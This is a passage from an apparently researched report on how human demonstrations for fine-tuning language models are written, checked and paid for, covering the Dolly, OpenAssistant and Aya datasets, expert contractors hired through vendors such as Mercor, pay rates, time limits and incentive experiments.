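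Only one person wrote the Zulu examples in this dataset, so a model trained on it would learn to answer in Zulu from that person's habits alone. Peer review also fails in a language with one contributor, because it relies on other contributors who can read the work. English had the most contributors, 130, though 95 of them were writing in a second language. The number of contributors was a poor predictor of the number of examples, which ranged from 79 in Kurdish to 14,597 in Malagasy.

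*Free Dolly* says that more than 5,000 employees wrote the Dolly dataset, and gives the same figure for the size of the workforce. If everyone took part, they wrote an average of about three examples each. Databricks says more cautiously in the dataset's documentation that "thousands" of employees contributed. A contest with an award for the top 20 contributors encourages a few people to write a great deal, so the distribution was probably far from even. The contest did motivate employees. The organisers had doubted that they would get 10,000 examples, but with the nightly leaderboard they had over 15,000 within a week.

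### What the checks missed

One Aya contributor misunderstood the format and made 3,684 submissions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic. Instead of writing a question and an answer, this person used the start of a passage as the prompt and the rest as the answer. The average language in the dataset has only about 3,140 examples from all contributors combined. Singh and colleagues suggest that adding an instruction such as "Complete the following partial extract of text" would have made the prompts suitable. Without one, the examples train the model to keep behaving like a base model.

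A short qualifying task would probably have caught this error on the first day. Entry tests are best at preventing errors of this kind, because the contributor was diligent and may have written good Somali.

OpenAssistant's volunteers could earn points by pasting in answers from ChatGPT. The guidelines forbade this, and moderators banned those they caught and deleted their contributions. The organisers also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model" and removed the messages containing them. Kilcher and colleagues concede that some copied text must have survived. The search may also have removed answers that volunteers wrote themselves. The guidelines told volunteers to warn users that the assistant is a language model and can be wrong on subjects like medicine and law, and someone following that instruction closely could have used the same phrase.

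Kilcher and colleagues tested the moderation with Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity. In a sample of 74,781 messages, moderators and users had removed 3,422, or 4.6%. The deleted messages had an average obscenity score of 1.97%, compared with 0.57% for those that remained, and also scored higher in the other categories. This is decent evidence that the system removed offensive text, but the test didn't measure how many factual errors remained, which is the harder problem for demonstrations.

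Dolly's faults came to light because Databricks published the data. The company later removed examples in which the instruction and the response were identical, and deleted leftover reference marks from passages that employees had copied from Wikipedia, the one website they were allowed to use. A model trained on marks like these learns to cite notes that don't exist. Cleanlab's *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset* describes many responses that contradict the passage the employee was supposed to draw on. Cleanlab sells software for finding such errors and chose its examples from the responses its software rated least trustworthy, so they show what kinds of mistakes exist but not how common they are. The documentation for *databricks-dolly-15k-curated-multilingual*, a corrected version of the dataset, mentions about 400 hand-edited records, but the editors may not have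 read the rest, so this number isn't an error rate either.

Some of these faults, such as a response identical to its instruction, took no expertise to spot, so at least some of Dolly's examples can't have had a careful second reader during the week of the contest.

### What the resulting models could do

In 2023, Kilcher and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on OpenAssistant's data. The table shows some of their results, and higher scores are better in all four columns. The first column of scores is an average over standard tests of language understanding, and the second is a rating from a language model that compared the models' answers. The third column gives scores on OpenAI's collection of mixed tests, and the fourth gives scores on a set of short programming problems.

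| Model | Language understanding | Rating by a model | OpenAI's tests | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Falcon 40B, base model | 72.29 | – | – | – |
| Falcon 40B, top-ranked OpenAssistant conversations only | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B, OpenAssistant mixed with other datasets | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Pythia 12B, base model | 60.33 | – | – | – |
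| Pythia 12B, OpenAssistant | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The Falcon model fine-tuned only on the volunteers' best conversations was rated higher than ChatGPT, but it scored 0.09 on programming, compared with ChatGPT's 0.72. The volunteers had apparently taught it to answer in a way that a judge liked, but had done little to improve its coding. Users likewise told the organisers that the OpenAssistant models sounded more human than commercial ones. Fine-tuning improved Falcon's language understanding slightly and left Pythia's unchanged, despite the paper's claim of consistent improvement.

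These scores can't show whether volunteers write worse demonstrations than paid contractors, because ChatGPT also had a different base model and far more training after SFT. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning separate copies of one base model on each group's answers to the same prompts.

Databricks said it did not expect Dolly 2.0 to be state of the art. Its announcement includes a sample in which the model uses a page of Databricks' documentation to explain how to create a type of database server. According to the page, users who create one through the programming interface must specify "serverless" if they want that option, but Dolly answered that they must specify "pro". Cleanlab found the same kind of mistake in the training data, where some answers contradicted the passages they were based on. A 12-billion-parameter model from 2023 would have made such mistakes whatever it was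 trained on, so one sample can't show that Dolly learned to make them from the employees' answers. But nobody at Databricks seems to have noticed the error before publishing it, and the same employees had been checking each other's answers.

Singh and colleagues released data and tools but no assistant. They predicted that models trained on the Aya Dataset would write longer and more natural answers because its answers are longer than those in comparable datasets. They also included it in a collection of 513 million examples, nearly all from templates and machine translation. The volunteers' examples make up 0.04% of that collection, so one could learn very little about their writing from a model trained on all of it unless the developer gave their examples extra weight.

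## When are domain experts hired, and what do they add?

Databricks let its employees skip questions outside their competence, but a developer that wants its assistant to handle tax law or kidney disease needs writers who know those subjects. Since 2024 developers have hired such experts in large numbers, mostly through vendors. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among the companies that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for this work.

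### Why general contractors were no longer enough

A demonstration can improve a model only if it is better, in at least one respect, than what the model would have written. In 2022 any careful writer could do better than GPT-3, which often failed to attempt the task at all. Later models give fluent and often correct answers to professional questions. A generalist who tries to write a better answer may well add mistakes that the model would not have made, and SFT then trains the model to make them.

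Generalists also have trouble recognising the better of two specialist answers. If two answers recommend different doses of a drug for a patient with failing kidneys, a generalist can tell which one is clearer and will probably choose it, whether or not the dose is safe. This kind of grading produced chatbots that were very good at sounding smart but too unreliable to be useful, according to *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Dzieza adds that by about the start of 2025 people in the industry were worrying that progress had levelled off.

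Dzieza explains that a model can learn to program by trial and error because a computer can check whether code compiles and prints the right output. No program can check a financial analysis or an advertisement in the same way, so developers began paying professionals to define good work in their fields. The definitions had to be detailed enough for someone else to test an answer against them.

### From generalists to specialists

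Programmers were among the first specialists that vendors sought in large numbers. Mercor started in 2023 as a jobs platform that matched overseas engineers with technology companies. *Feeding the machine*, published in The Verge in December 2025, reports that Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024. AI developers made so many similar requests that Mercor became a supplier of training data. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, now says its network has more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Surge AI, which supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, counts hundreds of thousands of workers.

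Handshake, a careers site for students and graduates, entered the business in 2025. According to Slashdot's *College Grads Are Pursuing a New Career Path*, by July it had recruited over 1,000 trainers in six months, in subjects that included virology, music and quantum mechanics.

xAI made the most abrupt switch from generalists to specialists. It employed its own "tutors" to label and explain data for its chatbot, Grok. In September 2025 it gave them skills tests that, according to The Decoder, were supposed to determine their future roles. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* says the layoffs came on 12 September. An email to staff, quoted in The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025), said "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The next day xAI announced it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

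The tutors mostly categorised data, so the cuts are better evidence about general annotators than about general demonstrators. The new policy also changed quickly. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) reported that xAI was advertising for traders, portfolio managers and credit analysts. By June it had paused hiring specialists, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). A company might pause because it has enough specialists, is short of money or has found that they don't help. The pause is therefore weak evidence about their value, and so is the original promise of a tenfold increase.

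Other developers kept recruiting experts. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers building financial models, and Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) mentions reports that the company was also working with Juilliard music students to teach a model to compose. The shift to experts is far from complete, though. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) puts experts at 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

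### Finding and qualifying them

Vendors advertise heavily on LinkedIn and rely on professionals to recruit each other. Mercor pays a bonus for referrals, and one screenwriter told Dzieza that she found the company through a link in a Facebook group for members of the Writers Guild of America. Dzieza also says a weak job market has left many highly educated people short of work. A disproportionate number of the experts who apply are therefore likely to be unemployed or just starting out.

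"Expert" is a loose term. Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with master's degrees, doctorates and college degrees, a description that covers graduates in any subject. OpenAI's banking project includes current MBA students.

Credentials are the easiest thing to check, but they only show that someone once met a profession's standard. Interviews, which software now usually conducts, can cover experience. Some vendors also have applicants do a sample of the work. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, notes that some roles at Mercor begin with a written exercise in analysing prompts, answers and rubrics. Applicants to OpenAI's banking project take a test on financial statements and then a modelling test. The modelling test is much closer to the job than the sensitive prompts in OpenAI's 2022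 writing test were.

### What experts deliver

Most of the products in this table come from Dzieza's account of the work.

| Product | What the expert does | How a developer can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal answer, or "golden output" | Writes the answer the assistant should give | As a demonstration |
| Reasoning trace | Explains each step towards that answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself | As a demonstration of how to reason |
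| Rubric | Lists the criteria for a good answer | To score the model's own attempts |
| "Stumper" | Finds a request that the model gets wrong | To aim training at its weaknesses |
| Simulated workplace | Invents the documents of a business | To set the model realistic tasks |
| Recording | Records speech, such as financial advice given over the phone | To train models that talk |
| Existing files | Supplies work from a real job | To test the model on real work, or train it |

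A single assignment often combines several of these tasks. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people each wrote a prompt, an ideal response and a detailed rubric, and each set took several hours.

Rubrics have an advantage over demonstrations because they can score any number of attempts during reinforcement learning, including good ones the expert would never have thought of, while an ideal answer gives the model only one sequence of tokens to copy. The Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* includes a discussion of why AI labs need rubrics more than raw text. Foody sells rubrics, but the argument here doesn't rely on his testimony.

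*Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers built a rubric for POLLUX, a test of how well models write Russian. Panels of experts proposed criteria for their own fields, from literature to law. Five of the researchers then took 22 criteria that seemed to apply to any text and compared all 231 possible pairs. They merged a pair whenever at least three of the five thought the two overlapped, because an answer would otherwise gain or lose points twice for the same quality. This left 13 criteria. The panels adapted these and added others for particular fields and tasks, for a total of 66. Graders score most of them as 0, 1 or 2, and any quality that no criterion covers goes unscored.

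Building simulated workplaces takes the most labour. Mercor assembles teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers, gives them email accounts and calendars, and has them produce a hundred or more documents about an invented scenario, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team uses the documents to create tasks that the model fails, then writes rubrics and ideal answers for them.

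Real documents would be more convincing, but they usually belong to an employer. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* describes a Mercor advertisement for a start-up's co-founder or chief technology officer who "can authorize access to a substantial, production codebase". Mercor said a few people had accepted. Ordinary contractors can also bring in old work. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal, in the story Mint carried, that its contract covers a worker's earlier writing or code only if the worker chooses to use it on a project. A lawyer who adapts an old memo for an assignment would presumably bring it under the contract, even if a former firm has a claim to it.

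Many experts never write a demonstration. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, Florida, who is on a team of 40 that writes prompts about fictional cases for a Mercor project. For example, the team might ask the model to write the developmental history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan, based on interviews with the pupil and parents, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answer, and a third adds further information.

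### One financial model from assignment to delivery

OpenAI's banking project, code-named Mercury, is a rare case in which outsiders know most of the steps. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, describes the project based on documents that Bloomberg saw and an unnamed person familiar with it. A financial model here is a spreadsheet that calculates how a deal would affect a company's finances.

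1. The contractor owes one model a week, for a transaction such as a stock-market flotation or the restructuring of a company's debts.
2. The contractor writes a prompt that asks for the model in simple terms.
3. The contractor builds the model in Excel and follows the industry's conventions, which extend to the size of the margins and the use of italics for percentages.
4. A reviewer sends back comments, and the contractor fixes any problems.
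5. The finished work goes into OpenAI's systems.

How OpenAI then uses the spreadsheet isn't public. It could be a demonstration, a reference for grading its model's attempts, or a test. The company said only that experts help it "to improve and evaluate" its models and that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay them.

If 100 contractors each delivered a financial model every week, they would produce about 5,000 a year. That is well under half the number of demonstrations behind InstructGPT, though most of those were no longer than a paragraph. An outsider could have copied the formatting from a style guide and checked that the totals added up, but it would probably take a banker to notice a repayment schedule that no lender would accept. The reviewer in the fourth step therefore needs to be a banker too. It is not known whether Mercury's reviewers are bankers. Several professionals on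 Mercor's projects complained to Dzieza about managers in their twenties who barely understood the fields they were trying to automate.

### Comparisons of experts and non-experts

Researchers could test directly what experts add by training copies of one base model on answers from experts and non-experts, then having specialists judge the results. Apart from the specialist judges, this is the same experiment that would settle the question about volunteers. Published experiments like this in medicine, law or code appear to be rare. The closest evidence compares the writing or labels people produce, so it doesn't show how much of any difference would remain in the trained models.

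*ALFA* (2025), a study of how to train models to ask patients good questions, compares questions written by experts and non-experts on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where members can upload medical credentials to be tagged as experts. Few patients had received questions from both groups, so the researchers used a separate set of cases for each. Five of the researchers' own models wrote questions for all the cases, and a language model judged each person's question against the models' questions. Experts won 50.52% of these comparisons, and non-experts won 35.87%.

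A rough calculation turns these figures into a direct contest. It assumes that the two sets of cases were equally hard and that relative odds of winning carry over from one opponent to another, as they do in the standard reward model. If p is the probability that an expert's question beats a non-expert's, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.5052/0.4948}{0.3587/0.6413}\approx 1.83$$

which makes p about 65%. On this estimate the non-expert would still win about a third of the time.

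The result is also somewhat circular. The researchers assume that experts should do better and present the gap as a sign that their automated judge is accurate, so the gap can't also be independent evidence that experts do better. The study trained models, but it did not train separate ones on the experts' and non-experts' questions.

A direct experiment wouldn't need many test prompts. If specialists preferred the expert-trained model 65% of the time, 85 prompts would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they preferred it only 55% of the time, the experiment would need about 780 prompts for the same chance.

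In law, *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) found that models fine-tuned on experts' labels classified legal reasoning more accurately than models given only instructions and examples in a prompt. The experts labelled passages rather than writing answers, and current models might do much better with prompting than those of 2023. The finding is a reason to collect labels for a hard task, but the study didn't compare experts with laypeople, so it can't show how much worse a layperson's labels would have been.

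### Is expertise worth its price?

Mercor's experts earn on average more than three times as much per hour as the typical AI trainer, according to company figures reported by Dagens PS. Whether an expert is worth the higher pay depends mostly on the prompt. If a generalist's answer would be worse than the model's own, collecting three is worse than collecting one, and the only choice is between an expert and no demonstration. For a birthday message or a meeting summary, three careful answers from generalists would probably be worth more than one from a specialist such as a cardiologist.

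Foody also says that demand from AI labs is three to four times what Mercor can supply. He has an interest in saying so, but the labs' spending is real, and they can run comparisons that outsiders never see. Their spending is some evidence that experts help, though weaker than it looks, because competing companies often buy things before they know whether they work.

Experts can also know their subject and still write poor training material. Martynov and colleagues selected, trained and examined their experts before asking them to write 2,100 prompts for POLLUX. Two of the researchers then checked the prompts and returned 16% for revision because they didn't match the assigned type of task or level of difficulty. These mismatches weren't factual errors, and the prompts were for a test rather than for training. But an expert who misreads a specification for a prompt could easily misread one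 for a demonstration.

Some vendors also hire experts but make little use of their expertise. Dzieza interviewed an illustrator in her fifties who joined about 5,000 other people on a Mercor project for Meta, where she tagged the contents of Instagram videos. The work given to journalists is closer to their training. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes it as editorial work, such as judging whether text is clear and accurate. A general test of reading and writing could identify many people who can do at least part of this work.

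Disagreement among experts is harder to fix. The annotators in *Modeling Legal Reasoning* still agreed rather poorly after extensive training and discussion, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of the task and the ambiguity of passages read out of context. Experts have far more room to disagree when they write ideal answers than when they choose labels. If 60% of the tax lawyers writing demonstrations recommend one approach and 40% recommend another, SFT trains the model to recommend each at about those rates. A client would get one recommendation with no hint that the profession is divided. A developer can avoid this by asking its experts to describe the disagreement in their answers, but only if it knows the disagreement exists.

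Problems written to stump models go out of date as models improve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years. According to Dagens PS, he has then seen the latest version of ChatGPT answer them within half an hour. This is one person's experience, in a subject where models have advanced unusually fast. Still, once a model can solve a problem, it has less to learn from an expert's solution. The loss on that solution may remain high because the expert words it differently, but then training mostly changes how the model writes. A rubric stays useful longer because its criteria, such as those for a sound contract, stay the same, but it too stops being useful for training once nearly every attempt meets them all.

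Some expertise may never be written down. Kozak, the social worker, estimates that about 70% of effective social work is listening to people and connecting with them. When one family was living in a car, she visited the children every other day and phoned their mother several times a fortnight until they found a home. Case files record such visits and calls, but a model trained on them would learn mainly how to write case files.

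## How do pay and time limits affect what people write?

In 2026, vendors advertise rates from a few dollars to several hundred dollars an hour for training AI models. The rate influences who is willing to write demonstrations and how much effort they put into each one. Their effort also depends on how many minutes the vendor will pay for and how exceeding that limit affects their pay.

### What the work pays

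PYMNTS, Dagens PS, Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* and Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) quote pay rates that vendors or recruiters advertise.

| Work | Advertised hourly rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil rights law | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Medicine, through Mercor | $110 to $250 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | PYMNTS |
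| Finance, through Mercor | $60 to $180 | Dagens PS |
| Poetry, through Mercor | Up to $150 | Mint |
| Software engineering | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Describing and rating video clips, through Mercor | Up to $45 | Mint |
| Work in Swahili in Tanzania, through Outlier | Up to $12.50 | Infobae |
| Work in Tagalog in the Philippines, through Outlier | Up to $7.50 | Infobae |

Many of these jobs include grading as well as writing, so the pay figures don't show what demonstrations alone cost. Most of the figures are also maximums. Dagens PS reports that Mercor says its experts average $111 an hour and, based on data from three job sites, puts the average for all AI trainers at $31.

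Advertised pay varies nearly as much by vendor as by profession. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily summary of vendors' listings by the job board AITraining.jobs, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated rate on 4 December 2026. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, Surge AI's median was $300 an hour and Volga Partners' was $24. That category may include both surgeons and bookkeepers, which would exaggerate the gap. But in the typical kind of work, the best-paying vendor still advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying.

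Pay also depends on location, though the popular comparison overstates how much. Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, describes Outlier's Tagalog work as the same work that American physicians do for up to $180 an hour. A physician's rate partly pays for medical knowledge, so comparing the two advertised rates can't show how much of the difference is due to the country.

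It's hard to say how much the pay for demonstrations has risen since 2022 and 2023, because the best-known figure from those years is for labelling. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) cites a 2023 Time magazine report that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. Pay at the bottom of the market may not have changed much. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) puts average pay for small data tasks in Brazil below $2 an hour, although Dias did her research in 2023 and 2024.

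### From the advertised rate to the money received

circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, describes the work of a friend, R, who was studying mathematics and philosophy when he joined Outlier. He posed questions to a model and corrected its reasoning at the first wrong step, which is close to writing demonstrations. Outlier advertised $50 an hour. But half the tasks it assigned were reviews of other people's questions, at $25 an hour, and R earned nothing for a question that the model solved quickly. He had also done two hours of unpaid onboarding.

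Suppose R then worked 10 hours on each kind of task, but went unpaid for two of his writing hours because the questions turned out to be too easy. He would have earned 8 × $50 + 10 × $25 = $650 for 22 hours, or about $30 an hour.

Many contractors also get few hours. Dagens PS reports that Mercor claims to pay out over $4 million a day. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Dzieza's feature, gives the company's figure of about 30,000 people working on the platform each week. These figures imply roughly $930 per person per week, or a little over eight hours at Mercor's average rate, though they may date from different months. Hours also vary widely. Fortune (2026) reports that some contractors log 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much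 in an hour as another contractor did in a week, though the other contractor may have had a low rate, very few hours, or both.

Some work goes unpaid. Cook reports that Outlier's terms let it withhold "some or all amounts accrued" if it decides a worker has broken the rules. Dagens PS mentions a worker on another site who lost $3,000 when the company closed their account for cheating, which the worker denies.

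Two US lawsuits concern unpaid time. In one, Scale AI and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims for unpaid wages and expenses, according to Infobae. The defendants deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were independent contractors. As of 17 November 2026, the judge had not ruled on final approval of the settlement. The other suit, which is still in progress, alleges that Mercor deducted hours before paying its experts.

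### Does more pay buy better work?

Mason and Watts (2009) found in two Mechanical Turk experiments that higher pay led people to do more work, but not better work. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them to try harder. The details of the payment scheme did matter.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that more money could improve quality. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers a base of 50 cents to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. Workers who learned that everyone would get an extra dollar found 1.3 more typos on average than those with no bonus. Workers who could earn the dollar only by finding 75% of the typos that others had found also found 1.3 more. With the conditional bonus, total pay averaged 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50.

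The researchers told some workers that finding a single typo would guarantee the base payment. Among workers with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. The workers without the guarantee had apparently tried harder because they feared that the researchers would reject their work and refuse to pay. Ho and colleagues suggest that this fear also explains the effect of the unconditional dollar, since a larger payment gives workers more to lose.

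Bonuses did not always improve work in further experiments. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect. Workers who earned a bonus only if they found every typo that others had found did not clearly outperform those offered no bonus, perhaps because some gave up. Bonuses helped people spot differences between pictures, but barely helped them read handwriting and did not help them transcribe accented speech. People who spent longer did better in the tasks where bonuses worked, but time and accuracy were unrelated in speech transcription. Average transcription accuracy was 75.4%, so people had plenty of room to improve, but they probably couldn't make out the words however hard they listened.

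Laux and colleagues tested the effects of instructions as well as money. They asked 307 people to label 100 photographs of building entrances as wheelchair accessible or not. One group got precise rules, for example that a ramp needs a handrail. A second got incomplete rules, and a third got only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Some people in each group could also earn £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

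| Condition | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| General standard | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Precise rules | 85.6% |
| No bonus, all instructions | 78.2% |
| Bonus, all instructions | 80.1% |

The bonus made a clear difference only to people given the precise rules, who reached 86.7% with it. The small effect probably wasn't due to the size of the reward. The researchers told the bonus groups that the base pay was £4.50 an hour, and the task took about five minutes, so a £3 bonus must have looked generous.

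Precise rules had an advantage partly because a researcher had used those same rules to decide the correct labels. People given the general standard lost marks for breaking rules they had never seen. For example, someone who judged a gentle ramp without a handrail to be accessible would have been marked wrong, even though that judgment may have been reasonable.

### Which findings apply to writing?

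Nobody in these experiments wrote demonstrations for a model, and whether the findings transfer depends on what limits a demonstration's quality. Writing, like proofreading, usually improves with effort, since a writer with more time can look up a fact, test code or cut a repetitive paragraph. A large enough bonus would therefore probably help. But if a writer doesn't know tax law, writing about it is more like transcribing speech they can't make out, and the money would be better spent on finding someone who knows the subject.

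Bonuses are also harder to award fairly for writing than for finding typos, which Ho and colleagues could count because they had planted them. A vendor would have to rely on a reviewer's score, which rewards whatever reviewers notice and like. Aya's volunteers wrote longer answers once they had such a score, even though it earned them no money.

Clear rules should also help wherever the developer has a definite preference that writers can't guess. If a developer wants assistants to give a dose in milligrams and name its source, it's easy to tell the writers so. The weakness in the accessibility experiment matters less here, because matching the developer's answer key is much of a demonstrator's job. But Laux and colleagues also explain, drawing on legal theory, that rules work better for frequent and similar cases, while general standards suit rare and varied ones. Requests for poems, contracts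 and advice on a divorce vary widely. A rule detailed enough to cover them all would be very long, and a short one would make the answers alike in ways that nobody intended.

Mason and Watts's finding about quantity probably applies to demonstrations too. Higher pay per demonstration may lead people already on a project to write more. If only some of them do, the training set will reflect those writers' habits more heavily.

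### What a time limit does

Ho and colleagues offer a simple model of a worker deciding how good to make a piece of work:

$$U(q)=p\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q)+b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q)-c(q)$$

Here q is the quality of the work, p is the base payment, b is the bonus, and c(q) is what the worker gives up to reach that quality, mostly time. The probabilities are the worker's own estimates of how likely each payment is. The worker chooses the q that maximizes U.

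Fear of rejection improved the proofreading because workers believed that better work was more likely to earn the base payment. A time limit can reverse this if the vendor pays nothing for late work, because workers who exceed the limit to improve their work lose the base payment.

Suppose a task pays $60 an hour and is allotted 60 minutes, but takes 90 minutes to do well. If overtime is unpaid, a writer who takes the full 90 minutes earns $40 an hour. If late work is not paid at all, that writer earns nothing. The table shows the writer's pay minus what they could have earned in the same time doing something else at $30 an hour.

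| The vendor pays for | Stop at 60 minutes | Take 90 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All time worked | $60 − $30 = $30 | $90 − $45 = $45 |
| The first 60 minutes only | $60 − $30 = $30 | $60 − $45 = $15 |
| Nothing if the work is late | $60 − $30 = $30 | $0 − $45 = −$45 |

Stopping early is the rational choice under both of the stricter rules. A strict reviewer could change that if overtime is only unpaid, but not if late work earns nothing at all. With unpaid overtime, the extra half hour for a careful answer costs the writer $15, so it is worth spending if it reduces the chance of a rejection without pay by more than 25 percentage points.

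Writers who stop early are likely to skip checking first, because a missing check is harder to notice in the finished answer than a missing paragraph. They could also use a chatbot to finish within the time limit. Mint reports that Mercor requires time-tracking software partly to prevent this and has caught some contractors using AI to critique AI.

A time limit can change the training set even if it doesn't change how anyone writes. In a 30-hour week, someone who takes 60 minutes per demonstration writes 30, and someone who takes 90 minutes writes 20. The faster writer supplies 60% of their combined output, or all of it if the time limit leads the slower writer to quit.

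It is uncertain how much quality falls when a vendor cuts writers' time, because neither Ho and colleagues nor Laux and colleagues varied the time allowed. In the proofreading task, people found 0.42 more typos for each additional minute they spent, so losing three minutes might reduce the number found by about as much as losing the bonus. But people chose how long to spend, and conscientious people may both take longer and read more closely, so the true effect could be smaller. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with workers on different payment schemes and concluded that financial incentives can make people work faster but less well on a difficult task. A developer could measure the effect of time on demonstrations by randomly giving the same writers 60 or 90 paid minutes for similar prompts and having specialists grade the answers without knowing how much time was allowed.

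### Accounts from 2026

Victoria, a communications expert who asked Bianet not to use her real name, worked on a leading AI lab's project through a vendor. She says that soon after she began, the client drastically cut the time for each task, and workers got no pay for assignments that ran over. The workforce also tripled. Tasks disappeared within seconds of appearing, and she spent unpaid hours refreshing the page. She had been billing 20 hours a week, but billed a total of three hours in her last two weeks.

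Hers is one person's account, but others are similar. Infobae summarises Dzieza's interviews with more than 30 workers, nearly all of whom described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, also describes time pressure, unpaid training and waiting for work. People with complaints are more willing to talk to journalists and unions, so these accounts can't show how common such treatment is. By contrast, Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors call the pay excellent.

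Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers* reports that Scale AI disputes claims that it promised more than it paid. In late 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta that paid about 5,000 workers $21 an hour, and offered similar work at $16. Mercor defended the decision by saying that the new project had "steadier task volumes" and higher limits on hours, according to AI Productivity.

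That explanation could be right about some workers' incomes. Someone who works 40 hours a week at $16 an hour earns $640, and would need to work more than 30 hours at $21 to earn the same. Whether workers gained depends on how many hours each project provided.

### Who applies and who stays

Pay and job security also determine whose writing the developer gets. 凤凰网 reports that Katya, a writer who lost her content-marketing work to AI, joined a Mercor project to write prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria. The project paused two days after she started, and then a manager announced that it was cancelled. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. When Mercor offered her another job on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Few people with a steady job would have taken that offer, and someone writing late at night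 and afraid of losing the work is unlikely to write their best answers.

Such conditions suit people who badly need the money and people with another income who do the work on the side. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor, told Fast Company that his hourly rate at Mercor matches his pay as a physician, according to Dagens PS. He loses little if a project ends. The writers most likely to leave are those who need a dependable income and are good enough to find one elsewhere. Victoria quit after about two months to look for steadier work.

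Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, compare this kind of selection to bias in surveys. If the traits that lead people to take part also affect how they label, a different group of labellers will produce different labels and therefore a different model. The same reasoning applies to demonstrators, whose traits can affect the data even more because they choose their own wording.

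High turnover also wastes experience. When Victoria's project tripled its workforce, at least two-thirds of the people on it were new, and she says team leaders rarely answered questions about guidelines that kept changing. Some vendors appear to keep people longer despite paying less. Bianet reports that Yandex, the Russian search company, pays its experts much less than Mercor or Outlier but has a reputation for stability and good team leaders. Deniz, a consultant there, worked on one project for two years, until he and the rest of his team of 30 learned by email that it had ended.

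## How are demonstrations checked, and what gets past the checks?

Writers who passed a demanding test can still hurry when their paid minutes run short, and new recruits may misread the guidelines. Developers and vendors therefore check finished demonstrations as well as the people who write them. OpenAssistant and Aya left much of the checking to other volunteers, while paid projects usually give it to designated reviewers. Companies rarely describe the whole process, but published accounts of its parts suggest a sequence like this one:

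1. New writers produce a small trial batch, and someone grades it before they get more work.
2. Those who do well start writing for the training set.
3. In each review pass, someone other than the writer accepts, edits or rejects every demonstration.
4. A manager plants items with known answers among the ordinary work to see who gets them right.
5. Reviewers send the writers feedback, and the manager stops giving work to those who don't improve.
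6. The developer reads its own sample of what the vendor delivers.

Touvron and colleagues report that content managers reviewed the answers written for Llama 2 and approved those that were consistent with the earlier conversation, followed the prompt, contained no writing errors and broke none of Meta's safety rules. The managers could fix small faults themselves. They rejected answers that needed major changes and explained to the writer how to improve them. None of the four criteria covers whether an answer is true, although Meta asked its writers to be truthful.

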